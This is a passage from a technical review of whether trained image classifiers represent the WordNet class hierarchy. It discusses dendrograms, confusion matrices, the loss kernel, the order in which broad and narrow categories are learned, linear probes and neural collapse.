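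In the example, beagle joins tabby and airliner joins container ship, both at height 3. If the algorithm measures the distance between clusters by averaging, the two pairs join at 4.5. These heights correlate perfectly with the category tree, although the distances between class means had a correlation of only 0.87. Averaging replaced the distances of 4 and 5 with 4.5, which removed the network's only departure from the tree.

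Now consider a network with no hierarchy at all. Every pair of classes is 10 apart, but the researcher has a limited number of photographs, so the measurements contain small errors:

| Pair | True distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle, airliner | 10 | 9.8 |
| Tabby, container ship | 10 | 9.9 |
| Tabby, airliner | 10 | 10.0 |
| Beagle, tabby | 10 | 10.1 |
| Beagle, container ship | 10 | 10.2 |
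| Airliner, container ship | 10 | 10.3 |

The algorithm joins beagle with airliner, then tabby with container ship, and then joins the two pairs at a height of 10.15. Most people would dismiss this tree as noise. But if the names "tabby" and "airliner" had been swapped in the same errors, the algorithm would have separated animals from vehicles perfectly, and the correlation with the category tree would have been 0.83. The almost equal heights of the joins show that the grouping is weak in either case, but a diagram that shows only the order of branching leaves them out.

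The cophenetic correlation in its original sense doesn't help either. It measures how faithfully a dendrogram preserves the distances it was built from. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (2024) credits the coefficient to Sokal and Rohlf in 1962, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses it in this sense for clusterings of vision models. By this measure, the noise scores 0.85 and the class means with a real hierarchy score 0.87. The noise can score this high because, with few classes, a tree can describe even noise well.

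A dendrogram of 1,000 classes has 999 joins, so a reader looking for sensible ones will find some. In *Class2Str*, Saha, Varma and Jawahar (2018) took classifiers after flat training, froze their convolutional layers and trained a new final part that gives each class a string of zeros and ones. Each digit is a left or right turn in a binary tree, so the method produces a tree for any data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it put shrew, porcupine and otter on one branch, but it also put maple tree, lawn mower, tiger and worm on one branch. The strings for tiger and worm share six of their seven digits.

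As a control, Saha and colleagues replaced the learned strings with random ones. Accuracy fell, so the learned tree suits the network's features better than an arbitrary tree does. This is evidence that the features are somewhat grouped, but not that the groups match WordNet's.

Shuffling the class names can rule out only chance as the explanation for a match between class closeness and the hierarchy. The match might exist before any training, because photographs of beagles look more like photographs of tabbies than of airliners. To test for that, a researcher has to repeat the measurement on an untrained network or on the raw pixels.

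### Distances in trained classifiers

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) made the comparison for ImageNet in *Hypernym Bias* (a hypernym is a word for a broader category). They mainly used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and took tree distances from the full WordNet graph. They first passed each layer's activity through UMAP, an algorithm that places points in a space with fewer dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours near, because plain distances in the original space did not show classes separating during training.

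They measured the distance between two classes in three ways: between individual images, between class means, and by overlap. For overlap, they found the nearest neighbour of each photograph of one class in a sample of photographs of the other. They then computed the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour lay within a radius $r$, averaged that share over all radii up to a maximum, and subtracted the result from one to get the distance. This equals the average distance to the nearest neighbour, with each distance capped at the maximum radius, divided by that radius.

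| Part of ResNet-50 | Individual images | Class means | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Second stage | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Third stage | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Class scores | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

These are cophenetic correlations with WordNet. At a correlation of 0.6, a linear fit on tree distance explains 36% of the variation in network distance, so the network's geometry is clearly related to WordNet but still differs from it substantially. The choice of method makes a large difference in the first stage, but all three methods agree to within 0.03 in the penultimate layer, which makes that result more trustworthy. The match with WordNet also changes during training.

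The linear model predicted that a hierarchy in the inputs would weaken from layer to layer after long training. In this ResNet, the match rises through the early stages and then levels off, so the penultimate layer is not the worst place to look for the hierarchy. This may not contradict the prediction, because the linear model starts from inputs whose similarities already follow the hierarchy, while the early stages of a ResNet still have to produce those similarities.

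Malashin and colleagues give no shuffled-name baseline for these correlations. With 1,000 classes, shuffled names should give correlations very close to zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 0.6. An untrained network would be a more useful baseline. The trained network's first stage, which responds mostly to simple patterns, reaches about 0.3 by two of the methods, so some of the match probably comes from simple visual properties.

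*A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) calculates a separate rank correlation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using several WordNet distances. Rank correlation compares only orderings, so WordNet links don't need to be equally large steps. Calculating it separately for each class can reveal classes for which the match fails.

In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) measure similarity within a network by computing the cosine between the final weights $w_i$ of every pair of classes, which requires no photographs. In six networks trained on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller selection from ImageNet, these similarities came to align with WordNet early in training. One of their scores for this alignment is the cosine between the table of weight similarities and the table of WordNet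 similarities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This score needs a shuffled baseline even more than a correlation does. In the four-class example, it is 0.89 with the correct names and still 0.45 when beagle is paired with airliner, even though the correlation is then 0.

### Which classes a network confuses

Researchers noticed a hierarchy in classifiers' mistakes before they looked for one in the layers. A confusion matrix gives the number of photographs from each true class (rows) that the network assigned to each class (columns), so correct answers lie on the diagonal. If we list related classes next to one another and the network mostly confuses related classes, the errors form square blocks along the diagonal.

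Deng, Berg and colleagues compared several classifiers on ImageNet in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010). According to Alsallakh and colleagues, Deng's team also saw this grouping and concluded that visual categories are naturally hierarchical. The 2010 study came two years before a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, so hierarchical mistakes are not unique to deep networks.

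Alsallakh and colleagues examined convolutional networks that others had trained on the 1,000 classes. When they reordered the confusion matrices by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell into two large blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. Most of the errors in each block fell into smaller blocks within it.

Malashin and colleagues count 522 artefacts among the 1,000 classes. If errors were unrelated to the division between artefacts and other classes, about $0.522^2 + 0.478^2 \approx 50\%$ of them would stay within the same block, whereas more than 98% did.

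The grouping could also be circular, because an algorithm that reorders a matrix to bring out blocks will bring out some even in random errors. Alsallakh and colleagues got the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet, which doesn't depend on the errors. Results from Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-50 provide another check, with groups fixed in advance. The network names the exact class for 79% of photographs, and its answer falls in the correct one of three groups (animals, artefacts and everything else) for 97.7%. This means 89% of its errors stay within the correct group. With random groups of the same sizes, the group accuracy is 87.6% and only 41% of errors stay within the correct group.

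Some confusions come from the list of classes rather than the network. Alsallakh and colleagues found pairs of labels for the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "missile" and "projectile, missile". They estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes.

The confusion matrix is direct evidence about the network's answers but only indirect evidence about its internal activity. The network calls a beagle a tabby when the tabby score is larger than the beagle score, which depends on the final weights, the positions of the class means, and how far the photograph lies from its own class mean. Suppose that all class means are equally far apart, but photographs of unusual beagles lie towards the tabby mean and never towards the airliner mean. The confusion matrix then has a clear block even though the distances between means contain no hierarchy. The overlap measure could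 still detect these photographs. Conversely, if the beagle and tabby means are close together but every photograph lies almost exactly on its class mean, the network makes no errors and the matrix has no blocks.

### The small probabilities of wrong answers

A confusion matrix only records the class with the highest score. The probabilities of the other classes contain more information, and they are available for every photograph, including those the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a beagle a probability of 0.98 for "beagle", 0.001 for "tabby" and 0.0000001 for "airliner". Both wrong classes have very low probabilities, but the probability for "tabby" is 10,000 times that for "airliner".

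Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the knowledge in a neural network*, used such probabilities to train a small network to imitate a large one. To make the small values count, they divide all the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The ratio between two probabilities is now $e^{(s_i - s_j)/T}$. With $T = 4$, the ratio of 10,000 between "tabby" and "airliner" shrinks to 10. The small network can learn from a single photograph that a beagle is more like a tabby than an airliner, information that the photograph's one-hot label doesn't contain.

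The flat loss did not require this information, since exchanging the values for "tabby" and "airliner" would have left the loss unchanged. The difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's values, $(w_{\text{tabby}} - w_{\text{airliner}}) \cdot h(x)$, plus a constant. Soft outputs therefore reveal more about that layer than confusions do, but only along the directions determined by the final weights.

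### Similarity through shared weights

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measures similarity by whether a network's losses on two photographs depend on the same weights, rather than by distances or answers. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a trained network and records each copy's loss on each photograph. Two photographs count as similar if the alterations that raise the loss on one also tend to raise it on the other.

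The copies are not arbitrary. If $w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $L(w)$ for the training loss, the method samples weights $w$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta L(w)} \cdot e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2}$$

The factor with $\beta$ favours copies that still classify well, and the factor with $\gamma$ keeps them close to the original. The loss kernel is the covariance of two photographs' losses across the copies:

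$$K(x, x') = \text{Cov}_w\left[\ell(x; w),\, \ell(x'; w)\right]$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation. Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a small network trained to do addition and division with remainders. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger.

They then applied it to Inception-v1, an older convolutional network, with 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 7,500 sampled copies. For each photograph, they took the 30 most similar ones with a different label and counted how often the labels shared an ancestor at a given depth in WordNet. They divided this rate by the rate for all pairs to get the "lift". If 80% of the similar pairs share such an ancestor and 40% of all pairs do, the lift is 2. The measured lift was above 1 and highest at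 intermediate depths. Ancestors near the root cover so many classes that sharing one means little, and those near the leaves cover few.

Adam and colleagues also applied the method to the network before training. Apart from a few outliers, they found no coherent structure. The photographs and the network's design were the same before and after training, so they cannot by themselves explain the structure found after training, and training must have contributed to it. The distance correlations lack this baseline. However, Adam and colleagues judged the untrained network from two-dimensional maps and did not report a lift for it. The comparison also applies only to this measure. The layers of an untrained network could still place similar photographs close together, and Adam and colleagues describe the relation between their kernel and similarity of activity as an open question.

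One weakness of the method matters for the comparison with WordNet. Random changes to one class's final weights raise or lower the loss on all photographs with that label together. Adam and colleagues could therefore recover every label from an untrained network after only ten sampling steps, so they excluded pairs with the same label. That may not remove the whole effect, because a change that raises the "tabby" score also raises the loss on every photograph of another class to which the network assigns some probability of being a tabby. Part of the kernel's hierarchy may therefore repeat what the soft outputs already contain.

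The result also depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100$, which allows larger changes to the weights, the most similar photographs tended to match in colour. With $\gamma = 1{,}300$, similarity matched colour much less and WordNet much more. At high values of $\gamma$, different settings gave nearly the same kernel. The same trained network therefore supports both the colour grouping and the WordNet grouping, and the size of the weight changes determines which one the measurement detects.

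## Broad distinctions are learned before narrow ones

Most of the measurements so far come from fully trained classifiers, but the four-item model predicts that the hierarchy is clearest partway through training. That model learns broad distinctions first because they are the stronger patterns, and Saxe and colleagues found that a network learns stronger patterns sooner. Malashin and colleagues tested full-sized classifiers throughout training to see whether they learn in the same order.

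The experiment used four network designs, each trained from random starting weights on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, which cuts a photograph into square patches and lets the patches exchange information. The smallest design has about 5 million weights and the largest has 86 million.

### Scoring a flat classifier on superclasses

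A flat classifier has no output for "animal", so Malashin and colleagues took the leaf class with the highest score and walked up the WordNet tree until they reached a superclass on their list. If the network calls a beagle a tabby, it gets the leaf class wrong but the superclass right.

This rule ignores every probability except the highest. Suppose a network shown a photograph of a beagle assigns a probability of 0.30 to "airliner" and 0.10 to each of seven dog breeds. The rule counts this as "artefact", although 70% of the probability is on animals. It may therefore underestimate how well networks separate broad groups early in training, when they spread their probability widely.

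The main test used three superclasses: 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else. The third pools the small branches at the top of the tree, so it groups scuba divers with fungi and geological formations.

With only three superclasses, a network can often be right by luck. As a control, Malashin and colleagues dealt the 1,000 classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. If $A$ is the accuracy on leaf classes and $s_r$ is the share of photographs in random group $r$, the expected accuracy on the random groups is

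$$A_{\text{random}} = A + (1 - A)\,c, \qquad c = \sum_r s_r^2$$

The network picks the correct group whenever it names the correct leaf class, and otherwise does so with probability $c$. Here $c = 0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.080^2 \approx 0.44$, so a network that has learned nothing picks the correct group about 44% of the time. The table gives the accuracies at the end of training. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

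| Network | Leaf classes | WordNet superclasses | Random superclasses | Leaf errors inside the WordNet superclass | Leaf errors inside the random superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 89% | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83% | 88% | 44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 88% | 44% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 89% | 44% |

ResNet-50 makes 21 leaf errors per 100 photographs. In 18.7 of them, the predicted leaf is in the correct WordNet superclass, and in 8.6 it is in the correct random superclass. The share of errors within the correct WordNet superclass is almost the same in all four networks, although their leaf accuracies differ by up to nine points.

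### Six epochs and sixty-four

Malashin and colleagues counted how many epochs, or full passes through the training photographs, a network needed to reach 95% of its own best accuracy. ResNet-50, trained for 200 epochs, needed 6 for the three WordNet superclasses and 64 for the random ones.

The two thresholds are different accuracies, 92.8% and 83.2%, so the comparison might seem unfair. To check, we can subtract the 44% that luck provides and ask how much of the remaining improvement the network had made. The answer is about 91% for the WordNet superclasses at epoch 6 and 90% for the random ones at epoch 64, so the thresholds are about equally demanding. For random groups, this corrected score also reduces to the leaf accuracy divided by its final value:

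$$\frac{A_{\text{random}}(t) - c}{A_{\text{random}}(T) - c} = \frac{A(t)}{A(T)}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch and $T$ is the best epoch. The random groups therefore measure how fast the network learns the leaf classes, with the same allowance for lucky guesses as the WordNet groups. At epoch 64, leaf accuracy must have been about 70%.

Malashin and colleagues repeated the count with finer groupings, and also with the animal classes alone:

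| Classes | Number of superclasses | Epochs, WordNet | Epochs, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| All | 7 | 25 | 109 |
| All | 72 | 31 | 114 |
| Animals | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Animals | 4 | 13 | 105 |
| Animals | 8 | 25 | 114 |
| Animals | 18 | 48 | 114 |

Both columns rise as the groups get smaller, partly because random guesses are right less often, so the ratio between them is more informative. With two or four groups of animals, ResNet-50 needed about an eighth as long as with random groups. With 18 groups, such as "domestic cat", "reptile" and "terrier", it needed 42% as long. This advantage shrinks as the categories become narrower, as expected if the network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones.

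The number of groups is only a rough guide to how broad they are. The 72 superclasses come straight from one level of WordNet and vary greatly in size, which may be why the network learned them faster than the 18 groups of animals. The seven superclasses are also affected by pruning WordNet to a tree, which puts each class in only one group. They include "domestic animals", with 123 classes, and "chordates", with 207. ImageNet's many dog breeds must make up almost all of the domestic animals, although dogs are chordates too.

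In the ResNet and ViT runs, the size of the weight changes shrank gradually over 200 epochs. A different training schedule could change both epoch counts, but it is less likely to remove a tenfold difference between two ways of scoring the same answers.

Alsallakh and colleagues had seen the same order in AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. After one epoch, its confusion matrix had large blocks for natural objects and artefacts. After the second, the blocks were more distinct and subgroups had appeared inside them. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. They judged this by eye from pictures of the matrices, so Malashin and colleagues mainly added the random control and numerical measurements.

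### Errors after the first twenty epochs

The network is still improving on broad classes such as "animal" while it learns to tell breeds apart. Malashin and colleagues observe that superclass accuracy never quite stops improving. At epoch 6, ResNet-50 could still put up to 7.2% of photographs in the wrong superclass, about three times its final error of 2.3%.

They also divided the error at each epoch by the final error. During the first 10 to 20 epochs, this ratio was much higher for the WordNet superclasses than for leaf classes. Afterwards the two ratios were similar, so the share of mistakes that cross a superclass boundary must have stayed roughly constant, at its final value of $2.3/21 \approx 11\%$. For a network that guesses at random, the share would be about 56%. The mix of broad and narrow mistakes therefore changes in the first tenth of training, and for the remaining nine tenths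 ResNet-50 corrects both kinds at about the same relative rate. The four-item model has no such second phase, because it finishes learning the broad distinction before it has half learned the finer ones.

ResNet-50 also improves on ResNet-18 proportionally more on broad distinctions than on narrow ones, even though both networks learned the broad ones first. ResNet-18 makes 44% more errors than ResNet-50 on leaf classes and 61% more on the three superclasses.

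Malashin and colleagues suggest that the classes in a superclass share visual features, so the filters for those features respond more often and train faster. They also tested a rival explanation, that networks learn broad categories first because they learn coarse visual patterns first. Those patterns, which survive blurring, may be enough to tell a dog from a ship but not a beagle from a basset. They blurred the test photographs and found that ResNet-50 relied no more on coarse patterns at epoch 10 than at epoch 195. A similar comparison for ViT-B/16 gave the same result.

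### The hierarchy in the internal activity

These results concern the networks' answers, which are only indirect evidence about their internal activity. Malashin and colleagues repeated their comparison between class distances and WordNet at different epochs and layers to see whether the hierarchy inside the network developed the same way.

In the top layers of ResNet-50, the cophenetic correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked near 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The lower layers had lower correlations throughout. This rise and fall fits the four-item model, but the decline may be small. In a comparison of distance measures, the penultimate layer had a correlation of 0.59. If that comparison used the fully trained network, the correlation had barely fallen from its peak.

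The curve also depends on UMAP, which reduced each layer's activity to ten dimensions. Malashin and colleagues used it because plain distances did not show the classes separating during training. They concluded that plain distances mostly reflect the overall shape of the cloud of photographs, and that UMAP corrects for this by adjusting distances for how crowded each region is.

That may well be right, but they chose the measure because it behaved as they expected. UMAP can distort longer distances, and the correlation with WordNet uses all pairs of classes, including distant ones such as beagle and airliner. UMAP also builds a new map for each epoch and layer, so some of the change between epochs could come from the maps. The early rise is better supported than the later decline, because Filus and Żarski also found an early match with WordNet in the final weights of six networks, which they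 compared without UMAP. A curve based on the original class means would show whether the decline is real.

### Small photographs and encyclopedia entries

Malashin and colleagues checked the order of learning on two other collections. One of them, CIFAR-100, groups its 100 classes of small photographs into 20 superclasses of five. A ResNet-18 with a final leaf accuracy of 77% again improved faster on the real superclasses than on random ones, but the difference was smaller than on ImageNet and clearest on the training photographs. They attribute the weaker result to the small size of the superclasses and the vagueness of some, such as "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2". The first reason fits the linear model, in which a branch with more classes gives the network a stronger broad distinction, but they did not test either reason separately.

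The second collection, DBPedia, contains 630,000 short texts in 14 classes, which were grouped into five superclasses. "Album", "film" and "written work", for example, became "work". The final error was 0.67% on leaf classes, 0.48% on random superclasses and 0.37% on the real ones. About 45% of the leaf errors therefore stayed inside the real superclass, compared with 28% for random groups, and the difference in accuracy appeared early in training. This is weaker evidence about flat training because the network was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it could have separated people from places before it was trained on any of the 14 labels.

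No other team appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment with its random control. The independent evidence that broad distinctions are learned first comes from the AlexNet result, which has no control for chance.

### Which layers separate the broad groups

Alsallakh and colleagues proposed that networks learn broad distinctions first because their early layers settle first. In AlexNet, the responses of the early layers settled within the first two epochs, while those of the deeper layers took longer. If the early layers are enough to separate broad groups, the network can do so before the deeper layers have settled.

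Alsallakh and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activity of one layer of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became easier to separate with every deeper layer. Alsallakh and colleagues reported that for broad groups, the early layers of AlexNet performed "close to the output layer", but they gave no figures.

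Malashin and colleagues disagree. They trained probes on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and no intermediate layer separated the three superclasses as well as the top of the network did. In ResNet-18, probes on the outputs of the four stages reached accuracies of 73.2%, 79.6%, 87.7% and 95.5%, in order, and a probe on the class scores reached 95.8%. Always answering "artefact" would give 52%.

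Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "close". After the third stage of ResNet-18, the probe's accuracy is only eight points below the top, but it makes almost three times as many errors. The first stage is far below the top by either measure, so these figures do not support the claim that early layers are enough.

The results of a third set of probes differ from those of the first two. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), tests a 152-layer ResNet and a larger Vision Transformer with 24 blocks on 300 of the ImageNet classes. In the ResNet, accuracy at telling animals from objects stopped improving at about layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 classes improved to the end of the network. In the transformer, accuracy levelled off at about block 11 for animals versus objects and at about block 18 for the 300 classes.

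| Source | Network | Broad groups | Training photographs per class for the probe | Where broad accuracy reaches the level of the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsallakh and colleagues | AlexNet | Several levels of WordNet | Not stated | Nearly there in early layers, without figures |
| Malashin and colleagues | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Animals, artefacts, others | 10 | Only near the top |
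| Doimo's thesis | ResNet-152 | Animals, objects | About 250 | About layer 124 of 152 |
| Doimo's thesis | 24-block Vision Transformer | Animals, objects | About 250 | About block 11 of 24 |

One possible explanation for the conflict is that animals versus objects is an easier division than one with a mixed third group. Another is that ten photographs per class are too few for a probe to find a distinction that a middle layer spreads over many numbers. Malashin and colleagues found that ResNet-18 probes were considerably more accurate when trained on the full training set, although the pattern across layers was the same.

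Depth probably matters too. Layer 124 of ResNet-152 is in the third stage, which has 108 layers in that network but only four in ResNet-18. A distinction that is complete by the third stage of ResNet-152 could easily not be complete until the fourth stage of ResNet-18.

The transformer result needs some caution because the network may not have been trained only on the most specific labels. Networks of this design have usually reached 85% accuracy, as this one did, only after extra training on a larger collection. If that collection was the full ImageNet, its labels included broad categories such as "dog".

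The probes thus support a more modest claim than that of Alsallakh and colleagues, namely that broad categories in a deep network can reach their final accuracy in the middle or later layers, some layers before the leaf classes do.

Another method, which finds groups without labels or UMAP, gives a similar order. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) estimated the density of photographs around each point in a layer of ResNet-152 and counted the density peaks. They merged peaks when the dip between them was too shallow to distinguish from chance, a safeguard that an ordinary dendrogram lacks.

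The raw input had two large peaks, one for light photographs and one for dark ones. This division had disappeared by layer 34. At layer 97 two new large peaks appeared, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts, and at layer 142 these two peaks still held 97% of the photographs. They then broke up quickly. At layer 145 there were groups of spiders, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles, and by layer 152 there was roughly one peak per class.

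The match between the two large peaks and the categories reached only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. It fell to 0 when the peaks broke up, although in the last layer the animal peaks still lay mostly on one side and the artefact peaks on the other. The measure penalises any split of a category, so it can fall even when the broad division remains.

Doimo's thesis also applies the method to AlexNet, where Alsallakh and colleagues reported early separation. The density had a single peak until the end of the convolutional layers, and even the later clusters mixed animals with man-made objects. This result doesn't support the claim of early separation, but it doesn't refute it either, because a linear probe can separate groups that don't form their own peaks.

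The layer-by-layer results from Doimo and colleagues and from the thesis describe fully trained networks, so they cannot explain why broad distinctions come first in training. Malashin and colleagues probed ResNet-50 at several points during training. Each time, the higher layers separated the superclasses better than the lower layers did, even early on, when the proposed explanation requires the lower layers to be sufficient. The probes used ten photographs per class and could have missed something in the lower layers, but so far the early learning of broad categories looks like a property of the whole network.

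## The argument that complete training erases the hierarchy

A classifier can go on learning after it gets every training photograph right, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the penultimate layer during this period and found that it moves towards an arrangement in which every class is equally far from every other. If a network reached this arrangement exactly, beagles would be no closer to tabbies than to airliners, even if the network had formed a hierarchy earlier in training.

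### Four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues named the process neural collapse and described it by four properties:

1. The examples of each class converge on their class mean, so all beagle photographs end up with nearly the same internal activity.
2. The class means become equidistant. Measured from the global mean, which is the average over all classes, they have equal lengths and every pair forms the same angle.
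3. The final weights $w_i$ of each class line up with its class mean.
4. The network's answer is the class whose mean is nearest.

They also proved that if the examples sit on their class means and the means are equidistant, the best final weights line up with the means and assign each example to the class with the nearest mean. The equal distances are the important property for a hierarchy among classes.

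The size of the angle follows from a short calculation. Take $K$ class means, subtract the global mean from each, and scale the results to length one. Call them $m_1, \dots, m_K$, and let $c$ be the cosine that every pair shares. The centred means add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i m_i\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The distance between any two of them is $\sqrt{2 - 2c} = \sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$.

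| Number of classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° | 1.633 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.491 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 1.415 |

Four such means are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. No set of $K$ unit vectors has a lower average cosine between pairs, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. The classes are therefore as far apart as they can all be at once.

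When points are all the same distance apart, no tree fits them better than any other. If we swap the names "tabby" and "airliner", every distance stays the same, so a tree that puts beagle next to airliner describes the network as well as WordNet does. The cophenetic correlation is undefined because the network's distances don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. In a dendrogram, all the joins would be at the same height, in an arbitrary order.

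Superclasses also become no more distinct than random groups of classes. When $K$ class means are equidistant and we sort them into $S$ groups, the differences between groups account for $(S-1)/(K-1)$ of the variance among the means. If we sort 1,000 classes into animals, artefacts and everything else, that share is $2/999$, or 0.2%, and sorting them into three groups at random gives the same share.

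### The experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They gave every class in a collection the same number of training images (600 for ImageNet) and did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping images during training. Training lasted 300 epochs for the ImageNet networks and 350 for the others. They trained 480 networks at different learning rates and, for each of the 21 combinations of collection and network family, kept the one with the lowest final test error.

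Because some labels are wrong, they treated training error as zero once training accuracy reached 99.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets. As training went on, the lengths of the class means became more equal, the cosines between the means moved towards $-1/(K-1)$, and the variation within classes shrank relative to the variation between them. These changes continued after training accuracy passed the threshold.

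They summarised the cosines by averaging over all pairs of classes, which can obscure a remaining hierarchy. Suppose the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet keep a cosine of 0.1 with one another, and the other cosines are as equal as this allows. The average deviation from $-1/(K-1)$ is only 0.006, yet the class means vary about 15 times as much along the direction that separates dogs from everything else as along any other direction. An average deviation close to zero therefore can't establish that a network has lost its broad categories.

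### From collapse to the loss of the hierarchy

The argument against a hierarchy in fully trained classifiers needs four premises:

1. Training continues well past zero training error.
2. All classes have the same number of training examples.
3. The penultimate layer has at least $K-1$ numbers, which is the smallest space that can hold $K$ equidistant points.
4. The place to look for a hierarchy is the penultimate layer's activity on training photographs.

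If all of this holds and training reaches its end state, no hierarchy remains there to be read.

Much of the theoretical support comes from a simplified model in which the internal activity for each training photograph is a free variable. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, write it for squared error as

$$\min_{W,H,b}\ \frac{1}{2N}\|WH + b\mathbf{1}^T - Y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

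Here $H$ holds the penultimate activity for all $N$ photographs, $Y$ holds their targets, $W$ and $b$ are the final weights and constants, and the $\lambda$ terms penalise large values. With one-hot targets, balanced classes and penalties that are not too strong, every best solution has equidistant class means. The formula doesn't include the photographs, so the model can't represent a resemblance between a beagle and a tabby or show what training does to it. Tirer (2024) makes this objection in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, writing that such models "mask any effect of the data on the extent of collapse".

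The four-item linear network does have inputs, and its hidden layer ended with a broad-to-fine ratio of 1.73. Equidistant means would give a ratio of 1. The ratio falls towards 1 in deeper linear networks, so complete collapse is the limit in which the inputs no longer constrain the last layer.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the claim that collapse is the best solution to more realistic network designs. But we can't infer from this proof how close an ordinary training run gets to collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) adds that whether collapse emerges also depends on the rule used to update the weights.

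### Training past zero error

Image classifiers in practical use often stop training well before this phase. Practitioners train them with data augmentation, so the network rarely sees the same image twice and may never classify all its training images correctly. Malashin and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-152 and found that random horizontal flips alone were enough to keep the network from reaching 100% training accuracy, and it did not collapse.

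There is also little practical reason to continue training on ImageNet. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy generally improved after training error reached zero, by a median of about a third of a percentage point. On ImageNet, however, it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet, and rose only for VGG, the least accurate of the three. Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with augmentation, reached 79%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise concludes, from the variation within classes, that collapse may not occur in standard training.

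Even when training runs long enough, the examples converge on their class means much faster than the means become equidistant. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs on small image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their measure of variation within classes fell by a factor of about 600, from 21.3 to 0.034, while their measure of how far the class means are from equidistance fell by a factor of about five, from 1.01 to 0.19. With ten classes, a value of 0.19 would allow one broad distinction with about 1.7 times the variance of each finer one. They did not test whether the remaining irregularity follows a category tree. The large and uneven "distances" they report between classes are not evidence about class means, because they compare how the layer's numbers vary together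 within each class.

The hierarchy concerns the positions of the class means, so a paper that reports neural collapse because the examples of each class have converged has shown little about the hierarchy.

### Equal classes and a wide enough layer

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) states both conditions explicitly, assuming balanced classes and a layer with at least $K-1$ numbers.

ImageNet nearly satisfies the balance condition, since its largest classes have less than twice as many training photographs as its smallest. Its many dog breeds don't matter, because the condition concerns examples per leaf class, not leaf classes per superclass. Other collections are far less balanced, with a few common classes and many rare ones. *Space Alignment Matters* (2025) treats collapse in such collections as something researchers have to induce. Still, imbalance alone isn't a reason to expect a hierarchy,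 because it makes distances between classes depend on how common the classes are, not how alike they are.

The condition on width fails for some familiar networks. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, enough for 1,000 equidistant classes. ResNet-18 has 512 and ViT-B/16 has 768, and 1,000 classes need 999. If $d$ is the number of dimensions and $K$ exceeds it, the average squared cosine between unit vectors must be at least

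$$\frac{K-d}{d\,(K-1)}$$

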